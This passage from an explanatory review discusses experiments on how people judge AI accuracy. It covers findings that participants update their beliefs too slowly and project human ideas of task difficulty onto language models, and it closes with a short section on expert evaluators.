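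The second finding is that participants changed their minds too slowly within each task. To calculate how far they should have moved, the researchers first asked what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. These answers show how firmly a person holds a belief, which the researchers expressed as a number of imaginary earlier observations, $n_0$. If $m$ is the expected accuracy before result number $t$, and $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, Bayes' rule requires a change of

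$$\frac{f - m}{n_0 + t}$$

For example, suppose a person expects 60% accuracy and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen nine answers. After seeing one right answer, they should raise their estimate by (1 − 0.6)/(9 + 1), or 4 percentage points. On average, participants moved about half as far as the rule required (52% in the main analysis).

This probably overstates how slow people were to change their beliefs. Their answers about what they would believe are imprecise, and errors in calculating the required change tend to make the measured response look weaker than it is. Only 3,430 of the 7,200 rounds met the strictest data checks. Less strict checks gave similar results, at 47 to 49%, but don't remove the imprecision.

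Participants were more likely to let the AI answer when they thought it was accurate, and less likely when they were confident in their own ability.

### What each experiment can show

All these studies recruited ordinary people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research. The studies differed in what participants judged and in what they could earn by being right.

| Experiment | Participants | AI they judged | Extra pay |
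|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfuss and Raux, predictions | 911, plus 222 who judged people | GPT-3.5's real answers | For correct answers and accurate predictions |
| Dreyfuss and Raux, delegation | 117 in the main sample | GPT-3.5's real answers to selected problems | For successful choices and accurate beliefs |
| Dreyfuss and Raux, chatbot | 905 parents | Dewey's real answers | For accurate beliefs |
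| Vafa and colleagues | Online respondents, 15 judgements each | Unnamed language models | None beyond a flat fee |
| Biswas and colleagues | 240 | Scripted answers | For performance |

The prediction experiment gives the clearest evidence of projection, because the researchers randomly chose which result each participant saw and paid for accuracy. The payments, 10 to 30 cents per prediction, were small but gave participants some reason to report what they believed. But the experiment covers only one update in one subject. The delegation experiment shows what happens after many results, and the chatbot experiment includes a choice with consequences outside the study.

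The survey by Vafa and colleagues covers far more subjects, so it is the best guide to which tasks people think go together. Respondents had no financial reason to think carefully, which might partly explain why they so often left their estimates unchanged. The survey's conclusion about GPT-4 also depends on BERT's estimates of what people would believe, since nobody in the survey had to decide whether to use a model.

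Only Biswas and colleagues compared the size of people's updates with a Bayesian standard. But the assistant's accuracy was fixed for each task, so their experiment can't separate the effect of a poor assistant from the effect of doing the grammar task.

### Three different errors

People can misjudge an AI system because they start with a wrong prior, are wrong about how well success on one task predicts success on another, or update too little. Suppose a system solves a hard tax problem, and a user wants to know whether it can reliably add up invoices. Suppose also that the correct prior probability that it can is 0.5, and that its success on the tax problem has a Bayes factor of 2.

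| Error | What the user does | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | Starts at 0.5 and applies a factor of 2 | 0.67 |
| Wrong prior | Starts at 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Wrong view of which tasks go together | Applies a factor of 10 | 0.91 |
| Too little updating | Moves half as far as Bayes' rule requires | 0.58 |
| Factor of 10 and too little updating | Makes both mistakes | 0.70 |

The user in the last row is close to the right answer because the two mistakes nearly cancel out. Correcting only the slow updating would make this user's estimate worse.

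Participants in the first experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux mostly made the second error. On average, they gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of solving a mathematics problem, close to its actual success rate of 82%, but they misjudged which problems it would fail. Telling them its overall score would hardly have helped, but showing them that it failed easy and hard problems equally often might have.

Biswas and colleagues found signs of the other two. Before seeing any results in a task, participants expected the AI to be 8 points more accurate for each additional point they scored on a five-point scale of trust in automation. The AI was equally accurate for everyone, so their priors can't all have been right. A wrong prior matters less as people see more results, but slow updating prolongs its effect.

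A wrong view of which tasks go together can last longer. The user could check the system's invoices to find out whether it can add them up, but might make the same mistake about the next task. The manager in the delegation example saw plenty of results on both types of problem and still misread them, because the manager combined them all into a single estimate of ability.

### Expert evaluators

These experiments don't establish how professional AI evaluators reason. They can run hundreds of tests, and they may know from experience which tasks AI systems tend to fail. That knowledge counts as a more precise clue in the formula for $\lambda$, so evaluators should project less than ordinary users. They might still project onto a new kind of system they have had little time to study.

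Dreyfuss and Raux cite some evidence about experts in other fields. In a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, access to GPT-4 made highly trained consultants less productive when they misjudged whether a task was beyond it. Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists high-quality AI predictions and found no improvement in their diagnoses, because the radiologists weighted the predictions wrongly. Expertise in a subject therefore doesn't guarantee good judgement about AI's work in it, though neither consultants nor radiologists are experts in testing AI.

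Biswas and colleagues also measured participants' knowledge of AI with a questionnaire. Those who scored higher expected slightly more of the assistant at the start, but adjusting for their scores hardly changed how much belief carried over between tasks. This is weak evidence about professionals, because even the high scorers were ordinary users. A better test would give AI evaluators and ordinary users the same results from an unfamiliar system, pay both groups for accurate predictions, and compare how much each group's predictions rely on what people find difficult.
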